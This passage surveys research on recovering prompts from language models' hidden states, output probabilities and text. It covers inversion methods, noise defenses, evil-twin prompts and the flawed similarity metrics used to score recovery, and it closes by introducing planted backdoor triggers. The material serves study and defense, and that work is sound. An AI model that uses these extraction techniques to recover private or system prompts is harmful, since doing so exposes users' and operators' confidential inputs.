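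Von Strauss proves that the map can tolerate errors of up to exactly half the margin, m. If an error moves each state by at most r, two states that started at least m apart remain at least m − 2r apart, because each can move towards the other by at most r. They therefore stay distinct if r is less than m/2. If r is m/2 or more, an error can move the two closest states to the point halfway between them, which makes their prompts indistinguishable.

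The same limit applies to an investigator who measures one state inaccurately and picks the prompt whose state is nearest to the measurement. If the error is below m/2, every other prompt's state is more than m/2 from the measurement, so the investigator picks the true prompt.

SIPIT's task is easier than this suggests, because at each position it only has to separate prompts that share all their earlier tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that it still recovers the whole prompt if the error at every position is less than half the smallest distance between continuations of the same text. They measured this distance in GPT-2 Small for 100 texts with 1,000 possible next tokens each. The average smallest distance rose from 1.85 in the first layer to 4.64 in the twelfth.

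The paper gives two figures for Llama-3.1-8B's smallest last-layer distance at full precision, 0.620 in one table and 1.274 in another. An appendix describes a pair 1.274 apart as one of the closest the researchers found. The two tables also differ for Mistral-7B (1.274 and 1.136). The paper doesn't explain the differences, which may come from using different samples of prompts. Both Llama figures are minimums over a sample, and the minimum over all possible prompts can't be larger than either, so 0.62 is the safer figure.

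### What happens when a computer rounds the states

Computers often round hidden states to save memory, which engineers call quantization. Suppose a program rounds each of a state's d entries to the nearest multiple of δ. Each entry moves by at most δ/2, so the whole vector moves by at most √d × δ/2. This is less than m/2 if

δ < m/√d

With m = 0.62 and Llama-3.1-8B's d = 4,096, √d is 64 and the condition becomes δ < 0.0097. Using the larger published margin, 1.274, would give 0.020. The earlier layers demand much finer rounding:

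| Layer of Llama-3.1-8B | Smallest distance in the sample | Safe rounding step δ |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.001 | 0.000016 |
| Middle | 0.129 | 0.0020 |
| Last | 0.620 | 0.0097 |

For comparison, the common 16-bit format bfloat16 represents numbers between 1 and 2 in steps of 0.0078, and between 2 and 4 in steps of 0.0156. So bfloat16 may not meet the condition if a state has many large entries. Prompts may still remain distinct in that case, because the condition assumes that every entry has the maximum error and that all the errors push the closest pair together, which is very unlikely in practice.

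Von Strauss tested coarser rounding on LLaMA-3 and Qwen models with between half a billion and 8 billion parameters, using prompts drawn from 100,000 web texts and film reviews. For each layer, Von Strauss used the largest entry in any state to set the range, then divided it into 256 levels (8 bits) or 16 levels (4 bits). No two prompts collided at the models' normal precision or at 8 bits. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers.

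The collisions were in the deeper layers, even though raw distances are largest there, because the largest entries also grow with depth. In this scheme, a single extreme entry makes the rounding steps coarser for all the others. Von Strauss acknowledges that a more careful method could do less damage, so the 1,713 collisions are partly due to crude rounding.

According to von Strauss, the condition on δ correctly predicts where collisions appear. The test is weaker than this suggests because it uses the 1st percentile of prompts' nearest-neighbor distances instead of the true minimum, so it leaves out the closest pairs, which would collide first.

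Rounding the model's parameters has a different effect. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the parameters of several models to 4 bits and found no collisions. For three models, the smallest distances between states grew by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.1. They write that these distances more than doubled, but their figures show this for only one of the three at 4 bits. Larger distances don't necessarily mean better separation, since all the states may have become longer.

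SIPIT also recovered all 50 test prompts from 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Rounding the parameters produces a slightly different model with its own forward map, but its hidden states are still finely detailed. If the investigator runs the same rounded model, as seems to have been the case in this test, the data contain no error. Rounding the hidden states themselves loses information, which the investigator can't restore by using the same software.

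### Long and repetitive prompts

The margin is about telling prompts apart perfectly. Von Strauss also measures how badly wrong an answer can be, using the co-Lipschitz constant α, which is the smallest value of

‖F(s) − F(s′)‖ / (number of positions at which s and s′ have different tokens)

over pairs of prompts of the same length. If α is large, prompts that differ in many places must have states that are far apart. Suppose a measurement is off by at most e, and an investigator picks any prompt whose state is within e of it. The chosen state is then at most 2e from the true one, so the chosen prompt has at most 2e/α wrong tokens. With α = 0.01 and e = 0.05, for example, at most 10 tokens are wrong. This is closer to what Hadamard meant by stability than the all-or-nothing guarantee that the margin gives.

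To estimate α, von Strauss drew 50,000 random pairs of prompts for each layer and took the value that only 1% of the pairs fell below. This estimate tended to shrink as the prompts grew from 16 to 512 tokens, especially in the larger models. Margins adjusted for vector length stayed about the same.

The estimate probably falls for long prompts partly because of how it is calculated, which would make the fall weaker evidence of a problem with long prompts. Two unrelated texts of 512 tokens differ at almost every position, so the distance between their states is divided by about 500, instead of 16 for texts of 16 tokens. If that distance is no larger for the longer texts, the ratio is some 30 times smaller. This could happen even if changing one word moved the state just as much in a long prompt as in a short one.

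In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) give stronger evidence that length matters. They compare a sequence with a copy in which the last token appears once more, such as a hundred 1s and a hundred and one 1s. They prove that if information about position fades with distance, the final states of the two sequences become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow, which they call representational collapse. Attention takes a weighted average of its inputs, and one more 1 hardly changes the average of a long row of 1s.

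In Gemma 7B, the difference between the states for two such rows was close to the limit of the computer's precision at around 50 digits. Sequences of varied digits remained distinguishable at greater lengths, although their states also drew closer together as the sequences grew. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart. Barbero and colleagues expect the collapse to occur in shorter sequences when precision is lower.

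This doesn't contradict the injectivity theorem, which allows two states to be arbitrarily close as long as they differ. It can also be reconciled with another finding by Nikolaou and colleagues, that the smallest distance between prompts in GPT-2 rises with length at first and then levels off, because they measured ordinary text, which rarely contains long repetitive sequences. The closest pairs they found in Llama and Mistral were pieces of code that were identical except for extra line breaks at the end, and Barbero and colleagues use nearly the same construction. So the smallest distance in a sample of ordinary prompts can be well above zero even if the smallest distance over all prompts is close to zero.

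An observer with the states at every position could tell these examples apart, because a hundred and one 1s produce one more state than a hundred 1s do. The collapse is a problem for an observer who has only the last state.

A count of bits, not drawn from any of these papers, shows that a single state can't distinguish all long prompts in any network. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits. Picking one token from Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 takes log₂(128,256) ≈ 17 bits. Beyond about 3,860 tokens, there are therefore more possible prompts of a given length than distinct vectors, so some of those prompts must share a state exactly. At 4 bits per number, the limit falls to about 965 tokens.

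The margin must become small well before that, even in exact arithmetic. If N states lie inside a ball of radius R and are all at least m apart, then balls of radius m/2 around them don't overlap, and together they must fit inside a ball of radius R + m/2. Comparing volumes in d dimensions gives

m ≤ 2R / (N^(1/d) − 1)

With the same vocabulary and d = 4,096, the margin for the set of all 1,000-token prompts is at most about 12% of R. For the set of all 4,096-token prompts, it is at most about R/64,000. The formula gives no useful limit for 20-token prompts.

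Both calculations count every possible string of tokens, including gibberish. Sensible text is more predictable and takes fewer bits per token, so a single state might distinguish sensible prompts considerably longer than these limits. Neither limit affects SIPIT, which has a separate vector for every token and needs only about 17 bits from each.

### Adding noise on purpose

A company that stores hidden states may want to prevent reconstruction of the prompts. Bell studies the obvious defense of adding Gaussian noise to a state before storing it. The aim is to add enough noise to hide the prompt without spoiling the model's predictions.

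Bell tried 1,536 settings across five models and 32 layers, varying the size and shape of the noise. The attacker received a noisy last-position state and had to find the matching prompt among 50,000 candidates. Bell called a setting moderately useful if the noise left the model's top next-token prediction unchanged at least half the time, and moderately private if the best attacker picked the right prompt no more than half the time. No setting met both standards, even when Bell lowered the usefulness standard to one prediction in five.

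Choosing from a list is much easier than reconstructing a prompt from scratch, so this doesn't show that anyone can read arbitrary text from a noisy last state. The test is reasonable for an attacker who already has candidate prompts, such as a set of known documents.

The protection that a given amount of noise offers also depends on what the attacker knows. On Mistral-7B, Bell found that concentrating the noise in certain directions cut a simple attacker's success to 7%, while other kinds of noise that harmed the model's predictions about as much left it above 90%. But an attacker who knew how the noise was distributed could ignore those directions and identified the prompt every time.

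Another of Bell's experiments suggests that half the margin is far too pessimistic a limit for random errors. It uses the decoder that sees the states at all 32 positions in the sixth layer of GPT-2 Small, trained separately for each kind of noise:

| Noise added to each state | Prompts recovered exactly | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 99.8% |
| Equal in all directions, standard deviation 5 | 22.6% | 95.3% |
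| Concentrated where predictions are least sensitive | 0% | 1.1% |

GPT-2 Small's states have 768 entries, so noise with a standard deviation of 5 in each entry has a typical length of 5 × √768, or about 139. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, the closest continuations in that layer are about 2.5 apart on average, so the guarantee holds only for errors below 1.25. The decoder still got 95% of the tokens right with noise over a hundred times larger than that.

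The reason is that half the margin is the limit for the worst possible error, which points straight at the state of the nearest wrong prompt. Random noise in 768 dimensions points almost entirely in other directions. Its component along the line between two given states has a standard deviation of only 5, whatever its total length. If the states are a distance D apart, the chance that the noise brings the measurement closer to the wrong one is Φ(−D/10), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For states 20 apart, this is about 2%. The decoder could also use the traces of earlier tokens in later states, and it had learned from its training texts which words tend to go together.

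The noise in the last row of the table defeated this decoder and kept every attacker with a candidate list to a success rate of 0.1% or less in all 32 layers. But noise that strong made the model's own predictions too poor to meet Bell's standard of usefulness. Bell met both standards by training a new kind of transformer, which makes its predictions from a narrow part of each hidden state and keeps the rest as memory. This transformer, however, was noticeably worse at predicting text.

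## How much of the prompt can be recovered from output probabilities or text?

Most observers can't see a model's hidden states. They see its next-token probabilities, only the largest few, or just the text. The full probabilities often keep all the information about the prompt that the last hidden state contains, but a short text can lose almost all of it.

### When the probabilities preserve the hidden state

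A model computes its logits by multiplying the last hidden state h by an output matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit of token i is therefore wᵢ · h, where wᵢ is that token's row. To get the logarithms of the probabilities, the softmax function subtracts the same amount from every logit. That amount cancels when we compare two tokens:

log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h

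Each comparison gives one linear equation for the entries of h, so D + 1 probabilities give D equations. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* that this is enough to recover a hidden state with D entries, or a fixed linear transformation of it if W is unknown. The D equations have to be independent. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 hidden-state entries and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the full probabilities supply 31,999 equations for 4,096 unknowns.

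The number of independent equations is called the rank. Suppose h has two entries, h₁ and h₂, and there are three tokens. If the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), the logits are h₁, h₂ and 0, and subtracting the third token's log-probability from each of the other two gives h₁ and h₂. If the rows are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 0), h₂ never affects the logits, so infinitely many states produce the same probabilities. This also happens if some change to the state raises every logit equally, because softmax then gives the same probabilities.

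Full rank guarantees a unique solution, but small errors in the log-probabilities can still cause large errors in it. With the rows (1, 0), (1, 0.001) and (0, 0), the rank is two, but calculating h₂ means dividing a difference by 0.001, so an error of 0.01 in one log-probability becomes an error of about 10 in h₂. Nazir and colleagues seem to have run into a version of this problem. Their method worked less well with the first D tokens in the vocabulary, probably because some of those tokens have nearly dependent rows, so they used D + 100 randomly chosen tokens.

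With full rank and accurate probabilities, an observer knows as much as one who has the last hidden state. Different prompts almost never share that state, so the solution is unique in exact arithmetic. But SIPIT can't find the prompt from the last state alone.

### Where earlier words leave their trace

In *Language Model Inversion* (2023), Morris, Zhao and colleagues were the first to recover prompts from next-token probabilities. To see how much information these probabilities contain about earlier words, they took 100 Wikipedia texts, replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym, and compared the model's probabilities before and after the change.

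They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which weights each token's change by its probability and can fall to nearly zero as the distance from the replaced word grows. They also stored the probabilities as 16-bit numbers and counted the bits that differed. Some bits still differed far from the replaced word.

The two measures treat unlikely tokens differently. If a token's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.6, its term in the divergence has a magnitude of about 0.2. If another token's probability rises from one in a billion to two in a billion, its term is less than a billionth. But both log-probabilities rise by 0.69, and both give equally good equations for h. Nearly all tokens are very unlikely at any point in a text, so most of the equations, and most of the information about earlier words, come from them.

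A changed bit shows that the earlier word had some effect, but the word may not be recoverable from it. When Morris and colleagues masked parts of the probability vector, their trained inverter relied more on the likely tokens. The least likely ones were only slightly more useful than a random selection of the same size, and recovery was poor until almost the whole vector was present. About 4,100 accurate probabilities determine the state, so an observer doesn't need the whole vector. The inverter may have performed poorly on partial vectors because it was trained on complete ones.

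Sampled text reveals very little about unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of one in a million appears about once in a million draws, so estimating its probability takes far more draws than most observers can make. However, some services let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens, and Morris and colleagues showed how to recover the hidden probabilities with enough of these queries. Their inverter needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary. Nazir and colleagues put that at 100,277 probabilities for GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with about 4,600 for their own method. A provider can prevent this kind of recovery by no longer letting customers adjust logits.

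### Training a network to guess the prompt

Morris and colleagues trained a second network, an inverter, to turn probabilities into prompts. The inverter is based on T5, a pretrained model with 222 million parameters that converts one sequence into another. They take the logarithms of the 32,000 probabilities, cut the list into 42 pieces and feed these to T5 as if they were words. They built the training data from 2.33 million user and system prompts of up to 64 tokens, holding back 1% for testing.

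Morris and colleagues' inverter recovered 26.6% of the test prompts exactly for Llama 2 7B and 23.4% for its chat version. Bell's decoder never recovered a whole prompt from GPT-2's last hidden state, although a model's last hidden state contains at least as much information as the inverter had. The two tests used different models and texts, but the contrast suggests that results depend heavily on the inverter and its training data.

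Many of the errors were plausible substitutions. The inverter reconstructed a question about Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* and the Nobel Prize as one about Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. Morris and colleagues found that the probabilities didn't favor either title, so the inverter had recovered the form of the question and filled in a famous novel.

Tests on unfamiliar prompts give an idea of how much the inverter relied on what it had learned about typical prompts. For the chat model, exact recovery fell from 23.4% to 8.2% on a set of coding prompts and to 6.6% on a set of conversations about helpfulness and harm. The target model was the same, and its probabilities should contain as much information about an unfamiliar prompt as about a familiar one, but the inverter had learned less about what the unfamiliar prompts usually look like. About two-thirds or more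 of its success on familiar prompts therefore seems to have depended on this learning.

The unfamiliar sets also differed in length, which could explain some of the drop, but their prompts do not seem to have been harder to recover in general. When Morris and colleagues asked the original Llama 2 7B to reveal its prompt, the best wording of the request recovered 36.5% of the familiar prompts, 61.5% of the coding prompts and 64.5% of the conversations. The inverter for that model recovered only 10.5% of the coding prompts and 6.3% of the conversations.

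Random tokens are an extreme test because they have no patterns for an inverter to learn. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller inverter of the same design on 400,000 random prompts and tested it on new ones of one to ten tokens. It recovered 3.9% of them exactly. A search method, described below, recovered 79.5% from the same kind of data, so the data was enough to identify most of the prompts.

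An inverter also learns patterns specific to its target model. When Morris and colleagues applied the inverter trained on Llama 2 7B Chat to the 13B version, its token F1, a measure of word overlap, fell from 75.8 to 43.6. An investigator who trains an inverter on the wrong version of a model can expect a similar drop.

### Following the probabilities through the response

Nazir and colleagues use the probabilities from many steps of the response. They compress each step's probabilities into D numbers, as described above, and give the whole sequence to a T5 inverter. They trained it on the same collection of 2.33 million prompts, with responses from greedy decoding. These are its exact recovery rates for Llama 2 7B Chat:

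| Steps of the response | Familiar prompts | Coding prompts | Helpfulness and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 16 | 40.5% | 23.4% | 6.6% |
| 32 | 47.0% | 59.6% | 11.9% |
| 64 | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

(The inverter in the last row learned from 32 steps, and in the other rows from the number shown.)

The later steps help because they make information about the prompt easier to extract. In exact arithmetic they add no new information, since the first set of probabilities already determines the prompt and, with greedy decoding, the prompt determines everything that follows. Nazir and colleagues found that models tend to echo their prompts, so a word such as "fear" in the response can reveal "afraid" in the prompt. Sometimes a prompt word became recoverable without any obvious echo.

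With more data, the inverter depends less on having seen similar prompts. After one step it recovered far fewer coding prompts than familiar ones, but after 64 steps it recovered more of them. Recovery improved much less for the conversations, and system prompts remained hard to recover. An inverter not adapted to system prompts reached token F1 scores of only 38.3 and 34.1 on two collections of them, compared with 88.9 on familiar prompts.

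### From all the logits to none

Skapars and colleagues measured how prompt recovery changes as the observer gets less data. Their search method, SODA, needs the model's weights but no training prompts. It represents each unknown token as an adjustable mixture of the whole vocabulary and changes the mixtures step by step to bring the model's output closer to the observed output. It then picks the token with the largest share of the mixture at each position and stops if the resulting prompt reproduces the observed output.

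The target was TinyStories-33M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, and the prompts were one to three random tokens long. The table gives the share that SODA recovered exactly within 1,000 steps:

| Known about each output token | 1 output token | 10 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the token | 0.7% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| Also the largest logit | 1.6% | 26.1% | 69.0% |
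| Also the 5 largest | 19.5% | 66.7% | 87.5% |
| Also the 100 largest | 91.8% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| Also all logits | 99.9% | 98.0% | 94.1% |

A low recovery rate can mean either that several prompts fit the data or that the search failed to find the right one. Skapars and colleagues' count of wrong matches helps distinguish the two. When SODA had only the text of a single output token, 98.2% of the prompts it found that reproduced the token were not the original. Together with the 0.7% success rate, this implies that SODA found a matching prompt in roughly 40% of cases. The main obstacle in this setting was that several prompts produce the same token.

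With 50 tokens of text, SODA recovered only 16.5% of the prompts. For the rest it found no match, rather than a wrong one, so the obstacle was the search. The bottom row of the table shows the same weakness, with recovery falling slightly as the data increase. Since more output tokens can't make the answer less certain, they seem to make this search harder.

Two logits for a single output token were enough to rule out wrong matches in this test, but they would not be enough for long prompts. Identifying a three-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,257 takes about 47 bits. One output token provides at most 16 bits, and two logits stored at 32-bit precision provide at most 64 more. Identifying a 20-token prompt takes about 312 bits, so many such prompts would have to produce the same output token and logits.

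The search also becomes much harder as prompts get longer. Given all the logits for one output token and up to 100,000 steps, SODA recovered 79.5% of random prompts of one to ten tokens. On prompts of 15 to 25 tokens containing made-up personal details, it recovered none exactly and got 2.6% of the tokens right. Larger vocabularies probably make the search harder too. SODA recovered 92.2% of five-token prompts to GPT-2 XL but 42.4% of those to Qwen-2.5-3B, whose vocabulary is three times as large.

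Morris and colleagues suggested that a provider could protect prompts completely by returning only text and always choosing the most probable token. Skapars and colleagues' results in the top row show that this protection is strong but incomplete, at least for very short prompts.

### What text alone reveals

Some responses reveal almost nothing about the prompt. *Uncovering Hidden Intentions* (2024) notes that there is no point in looking for the original prompt if the answer is only "Yes". *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the prompts "3-1" and "1+1", which both produce "2".

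Longer responses contain more information about the prompt, but also more details that the model added by chance. Li and Klabjan (2024), in *Reverse Prompt Engineering*, asked GPT-3.5 to infer a prompt from one response about ideas for start-ups. Its guess included customer service and cybersecurity, which appeared in the response but not in the prompt. When given five responses to the same prompt, GPT-3.5 left these details out, presumably because they varied between responses.

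Morris and colleagues also trained an inverter on one sampled response per prompt, and it recovered 0% of prompts exactly. Several later methods did better:

- Output2prompt, by Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, trains T5 on responses and uses about 64 of them for each prompt. According to Nazir and colleagues, it recovered 21.1% of familiar prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat, close to the 24.3% that their own inverter achieved from one step of probabilities. On the conversations about helpfulness and harm, the figure was 1.2%.
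- Ye and colleagues use the target model itself as the second half of the inverter, which requires access to its weights. They train an encoder to turn a response into vectors from which the unchanged model writes the prompt. Averaged over eight sets of user prompts, it recovered 10.4% exactly from a single response. For system prompts, it had eight responses to different queries but recovered only 0.4%, or two out of 500.
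- Suhail and colleagues train a model to write backwards. They start the target model from every token in its vocabulary, reverse the texts it generates, and train a new model to continue the reversed texts. After further training on 400 real prompts and their responses, the model receives a reversed response and writes a prompt, last word first.

Suhail and colleagues argue that the synthetic texts teach the inverse relationship and that the real prompts mainly improve the formatting. Their test on unfamiliar prompts suggests that the real prompts matter more than that. With 400 training prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations, the model's BLEU score, a measure of shared word sequences, was 63.1 on other ShareGPT prompts. With 30,000 training prompts from a different collection, it was 25.8 on the same test.

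Ye and colleagues' method also did worse on unfamiliar prompts. When they moved the trained encoder to four other target models, BLEU was between 25% and 58% lower on the conversations about helpfulness and harm than on familiar prompts.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

| Work | Data used | Target model | Prompt length | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | All probabilities, 1 step | Llama 2 7B | Up to 64 tokens | Identical prompt | 26.6% |
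| Morris and colleagues | All probabilities, 1 step | Llama 2 7B Chat | Up to 64 tokens | Identical prompt | 23.4% |
| Morris and colleagues | 1 sampled response | Llama 2 7B Chat | Up to 64 tokens | Identical prompt | 0% |
| Nazir and colleagues | Log-probabilities, 64 steps | Llama 2 7B Chat | Same collection as Morris and colleagues | Identical prompt | 51.1% |
| Skapars and colleagues | All logits, 1 step, and weights | TinyStories-33M | 1–10 random tokens | Identical prompt | 79.5% |
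| Skapars and colleagues | 25 tokens of text, and weights | TinyStories-33M | 1–10 random tokens | Identical prompt | 3.6% |
| Ye and colleagues | 1 sampled response, and weights | Llama 2 7B Chat | No set limit | Identical prompt | 10.4% |
| Suhail and colleagues | 1 response | Qwen3-0.6B Chat | About 25–30 tokens | "Exact", meaning unclear | 64.8 |

The first four rows use the same collection of prompts, so they are reasonably comparable. Skapars and colleagues used a tiny target model and much shorter prompts than Nazir and colleagues, so their higher score (79.5% against 51.1%) does not mean that their method is better.

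Suhail and colleagues report an "Exact" score of 64.8 and an average token F1 of 63.6. The "Exact" score may be the share of tokens in the right position. It can't be the percentage of prompts that their model recovered word for word, because average token F1 would then be at least 64.8. Token F1 combines the share of guessed tokens that occur in the true prompt with the share of true tokens that occur in the guess, so a prompt recovered word for word scores 100.

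The same method can get very different results in different papers. Morris and colleagues' inverter recovered 23.4% of prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat in their own test but 0.05% in Ye and colleagues' comparison. Output2prompt's recovery rate was 21.1% in Nazir and colleagues' table and 4.0% in Ye and colleagues'. Ye and colleagues used 15,000 training prompts from each set, so their versions of these inverters probably had much less training data.

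Nazir and colleagues also compare their inverter with *DORY* (2024), which uses the model's uncertainty about its own output to help recover the prompt. On prompts from one collection, their inverter has a BLEU score of 80.5 and DORY has 22.6. But their inverter had an advantage because it was trained on other prompts from that collection.

### What counts as success

Skapars and colleagues count only the original prompt as correct. Suhail and colleagues' formal definition accepts any prompt that produces the given output, although most of their scores compare the recovered prompt with the original. Li and Klabjan try to recover the original prompt but judge success by similarity of meaning.

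The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In Suhail and colleagues' tests, their own method scored 64.8 on "Exact" for prompts, while Li and Klabjan's scored 0.6. They then gave the recovered prompts to the target model and compared the new responses with the old ones. For similarity of meaning, Li and Klabjan's method scored 88.8 and Suhail and colleagues' scored 88.1, so a method that almost never found the original wording did about as well at finding prompts with similar effects.

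In one example from Suhail and colleagues, their model proposes seven candidate prompts for a response that gives advice on learning about competitors' pricing. The third is the original, but others are about marketing strategies or the strengths and weaknesses of competitors' pricing. A reader who had only the response could not be sure which prompt the user had typed.

Researchers usually measure how similar two prompts are in meaning by converting each into a vector, called an embedding, and calculating the cosine of the angle between the vectors. A cosine of 1 (often written as 100) means that the vectors point in the same direction. Poor guesses rarely score near 0. In Skapars and colleagues' test on longer prompts, methods that recovered no prompt in full and at most 2.6% of the tokens still scored between 57 and 60. Scores also depend on the embedding model. Li and Klabjan's recovered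 prompts scored 90.1 with one OpenAI embedding model and 71.2 with another. Nazir and colleagues left the measure out because its scores are nearly always very high.

A high cosine can conceal a large number of possible answers. Suppose that n prompts fit a response equally well and that the cosine between any two of them is 0.8. A guess whose embedding points in the average direction then has the same cosine with every one of them:

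√(0.8 + 0.2/n)

The similarity score falls only from 0.906 with 10 candidates to 0.895 with 1,000, while the chance of picking the original from the candidates falls from 10% to 0.1%. A vague prompt that is close to all the candidates can therefore score well without being any of them. Ye and colleagues' results for system prompts fit this pattern, with an average cosine of 92.8 and an exact recovery rate of 0.4%.

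In a 2024 contest on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, contestants received about 1,300 texts together with versions rewritten by Google's Gemma model, and had to guess the instruction behind each rewrite. The score was the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the guess and the true instruction, cubed to penalize poor guesses. According to *Business Understanding*, a contestant's notes, submitting the vague guess "Improve the text to this" for every text still scored 0.60.

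The same contestant's *Solution Summary* reports that another fixed sentence, which asked for an improved text with the same meaning and a different tone, scored 0.63. An ensemble of language models trained for the task scored 0.64. These scores correspond to cosines of about 0.857 and 0.862, so the ensemble, which read the texts, did barely better than a guess that ignored them. Adding the fixed sentence to the ensemble's answers raised its score to 0.66. About 2,000 people were making up to five submissions a day, so trial and error on the public leaderboard may explain some of the sentence's score. But adding the sentence also raised the ensemble's score on the private leaderboard, from 0.65 to 0.67.

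*Silver Medal in Kaggle Competition* describes another team that exploited the metric by adding generic prompts to its answers. The team scored 0.657, 0.059 below the winner. *Advancing Prompt Recovery in NLP* (2024) reports scores between 0.48 and 0.61 for trained models on the same metric. If its test prompts resembled those in the contest, the fixed sentence would have scored higher than all of these models.

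In *StyleRec*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) use a vague guess deliberately. They search for a "canonical prompt" that is close to most of the prompts in a training set, and fall back on it when an inverter's answer is poor. They also conclude that common similarity metrics are flawed for judging prompt recovery. *Solution Summary* attributes the problem to the task itself, because an instruction to use different words and an instruction to replace "beautiful" with "cute" can produce the same rewritten sentence.

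## How many different prompts produce the same behavior?

A judge's verdict on whether the behavior occurred contains even less information about the prompt than a rewritten sentence does. Two prompts almost never share a hidden state, but this doesn't help an observer who knows only that the behavior occurred. Similarly, every citizen may have a different passport number, but knowing only that someone was born on a Tuesday leaves about one citizen in seven as a possible match.

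Under greedy decoding each prompt has one response, so the preimage of a behavior combines the preimages of all the responses that the judge would accept. If N(y) is the number of prompts that produce the response y, the number that produce the behavior is

N(behavior) = Σ N(y), over all y that show the behavior

Even a very rare behavior can have an enormous preimage. If one 20-token prompt in a trillion causes it, about 10⁸² of the 10⁹⁴ possible prompts do. (Under sampling, the number also depends on the tester's threshold for the elicitation probability.)

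The number of prompts that produce a behavior isn't very informative on its own, because most of them may be gibberish or trivial variations of one another. Researchers have learned more by comparing prompts that have the same effect and by testing whether anyone can pick out a planted prompt.

### Evil twins

Many ordinary prompts have an unintelligible counterpart with a similar effect, which Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, call an evil twin. To find one, they sampled 100 responses d₁ to d₁₀₀ from a model given the original prompt p*. They then searched for the prompt p that makes those responses most probable, by maximizing

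Σ log P(dᵢ | p)

This is a maximum-likelihood problem. To measure how similar two prompts are in effect, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this time over whole responses. It is the average of

log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p)

over responses d sampled from the original prompt, and it is zero only if both prompts give every response the same probability. Since the first term doesn't depend on p, the prompt that maximizes the likelihood also minimizes the estimated divergence.

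The main test used Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, and 100 prompts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions. For comparison, GPT-4 generated a candidate prompt from the same responses. The search worked much better when it started from GPT-4's candidate than from arbitrary tokens, and in 92% of cases it then found a prompt closer in effect to the original than that candidate. One original prompt was a request for an opinion on the problems that AI could cause. GPT-4's candidate was a sensible question on the same subject, with a divergence of 14.0. The evil twin was a jumble of word fragments from several languages, but its divergence was only 4.3.

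If the divergence of 4.3 uses natural logarithms, a typical response is about 74 times as probable after the original prompt as after the twin (e^4.3 ≈ 74). An investigator who had both prompts as candidates and could calculate these probabilities would often need only one or two responses to tell which one the user had typed. So evil twins are poor evidence that several prompts fit the exact text of a response equally well. They are better evidence that several prompts can produce the same behavior as assessed by a judge, because a judge who checks only whether the response answers the question may accept responses to both prompts.

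Melamed and colleagues used such a judge to test whether the twins also work on other models. They gave the 100 twins from Vicuna 7B to each model, and GPT-4 rated from 1 to 3 how well each response answered the original prompt:

| Model | Twins with the top rating |
|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 71% |
| Gemini Pro | 75% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63% |
| GPT-4 | 62% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 54% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36% |

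All of these models date from 2023 or 2024. The twins may transfer so well partly because they keep some readable words. For example, one original prompt asks for a data model for a car-sharing driver, and its twin still contains most of that phrase, so another model could answer it by ignoring the rest.

Melamed and colleagues also tested transfer within the Pythia family, whose models differ only in size. Twins from larger models worked very well on smaller ones, but transfer in the other direction was weaker. These searches started from arbitrary tokens, so the transfer can't be due to words left over from GPT-4's suggestions.

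### What the strange tokens do

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined machine-made prompts token by token. Each prompt was ten tokens long and, under greedy decoding, had to make Pythia-6.9B write exactly the same continuation as a Wikipedia passage did. They collected 208 pairs of prompts and passages, with passages of 39 tokens and continuations of eight tokens on average.

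In 73% of the machine-made prompts, at least one token could be deleted without changing the continuation. The search uses a fixed number of tokens, so some tokens are probably there only to fill out the length. The last token was almost impossible to delete or replace without changing the continuation. It usually leads naturally into the first word of the continuation, even when the tokens before it make no sense together.

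Rakotonirina and colleagues then replaced each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens. For 76.4% of the tokens, at least one replacement left the continuation unchanged. The average number of such substitutes was 303, but the median was 15. Some tokens are fillers that hundreds of unrelated tokens can replace, while others are keywords with few substitutes, which tend to have a related meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".

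These figures give a rough idea of how many prompts a preimage contains. If a prompt has eight tokens with 303 substitutes each, about 2,400 other prompts differ from it in one token and produce exactly the same text. This count excludes prompts that differ in several tokens. The preimage of a judged behavior would be larger, since the judge doesn't require identical text.

Different readable prompts can also produce the same behavior. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in the original Wikipedia passages without changing the continuation. So ruling out gibberish can still leave an investigator with many candidate prompts.

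Melamed and colleagues had instead inferred that evil twins depend on nearly all of their tokens. They found that replacing tokens with a placeholder for unknown text generally changed a twin's effect more than an ordinary prompt's. But a token may have many substitutes even if the placeholder isn't one of them. The two groups also used different standards, since the divergence registers any shift in the probabilities, while greedy decoding often gives the same text after a small shift.

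### Searching for a planted trigger

Some researchers create a known answer by training a model to show a behavior whenever the prompt contains a certain phrase, called a trigger. They then test whether others can recover the trigger. The hidden response is called a backdoor or trojan.

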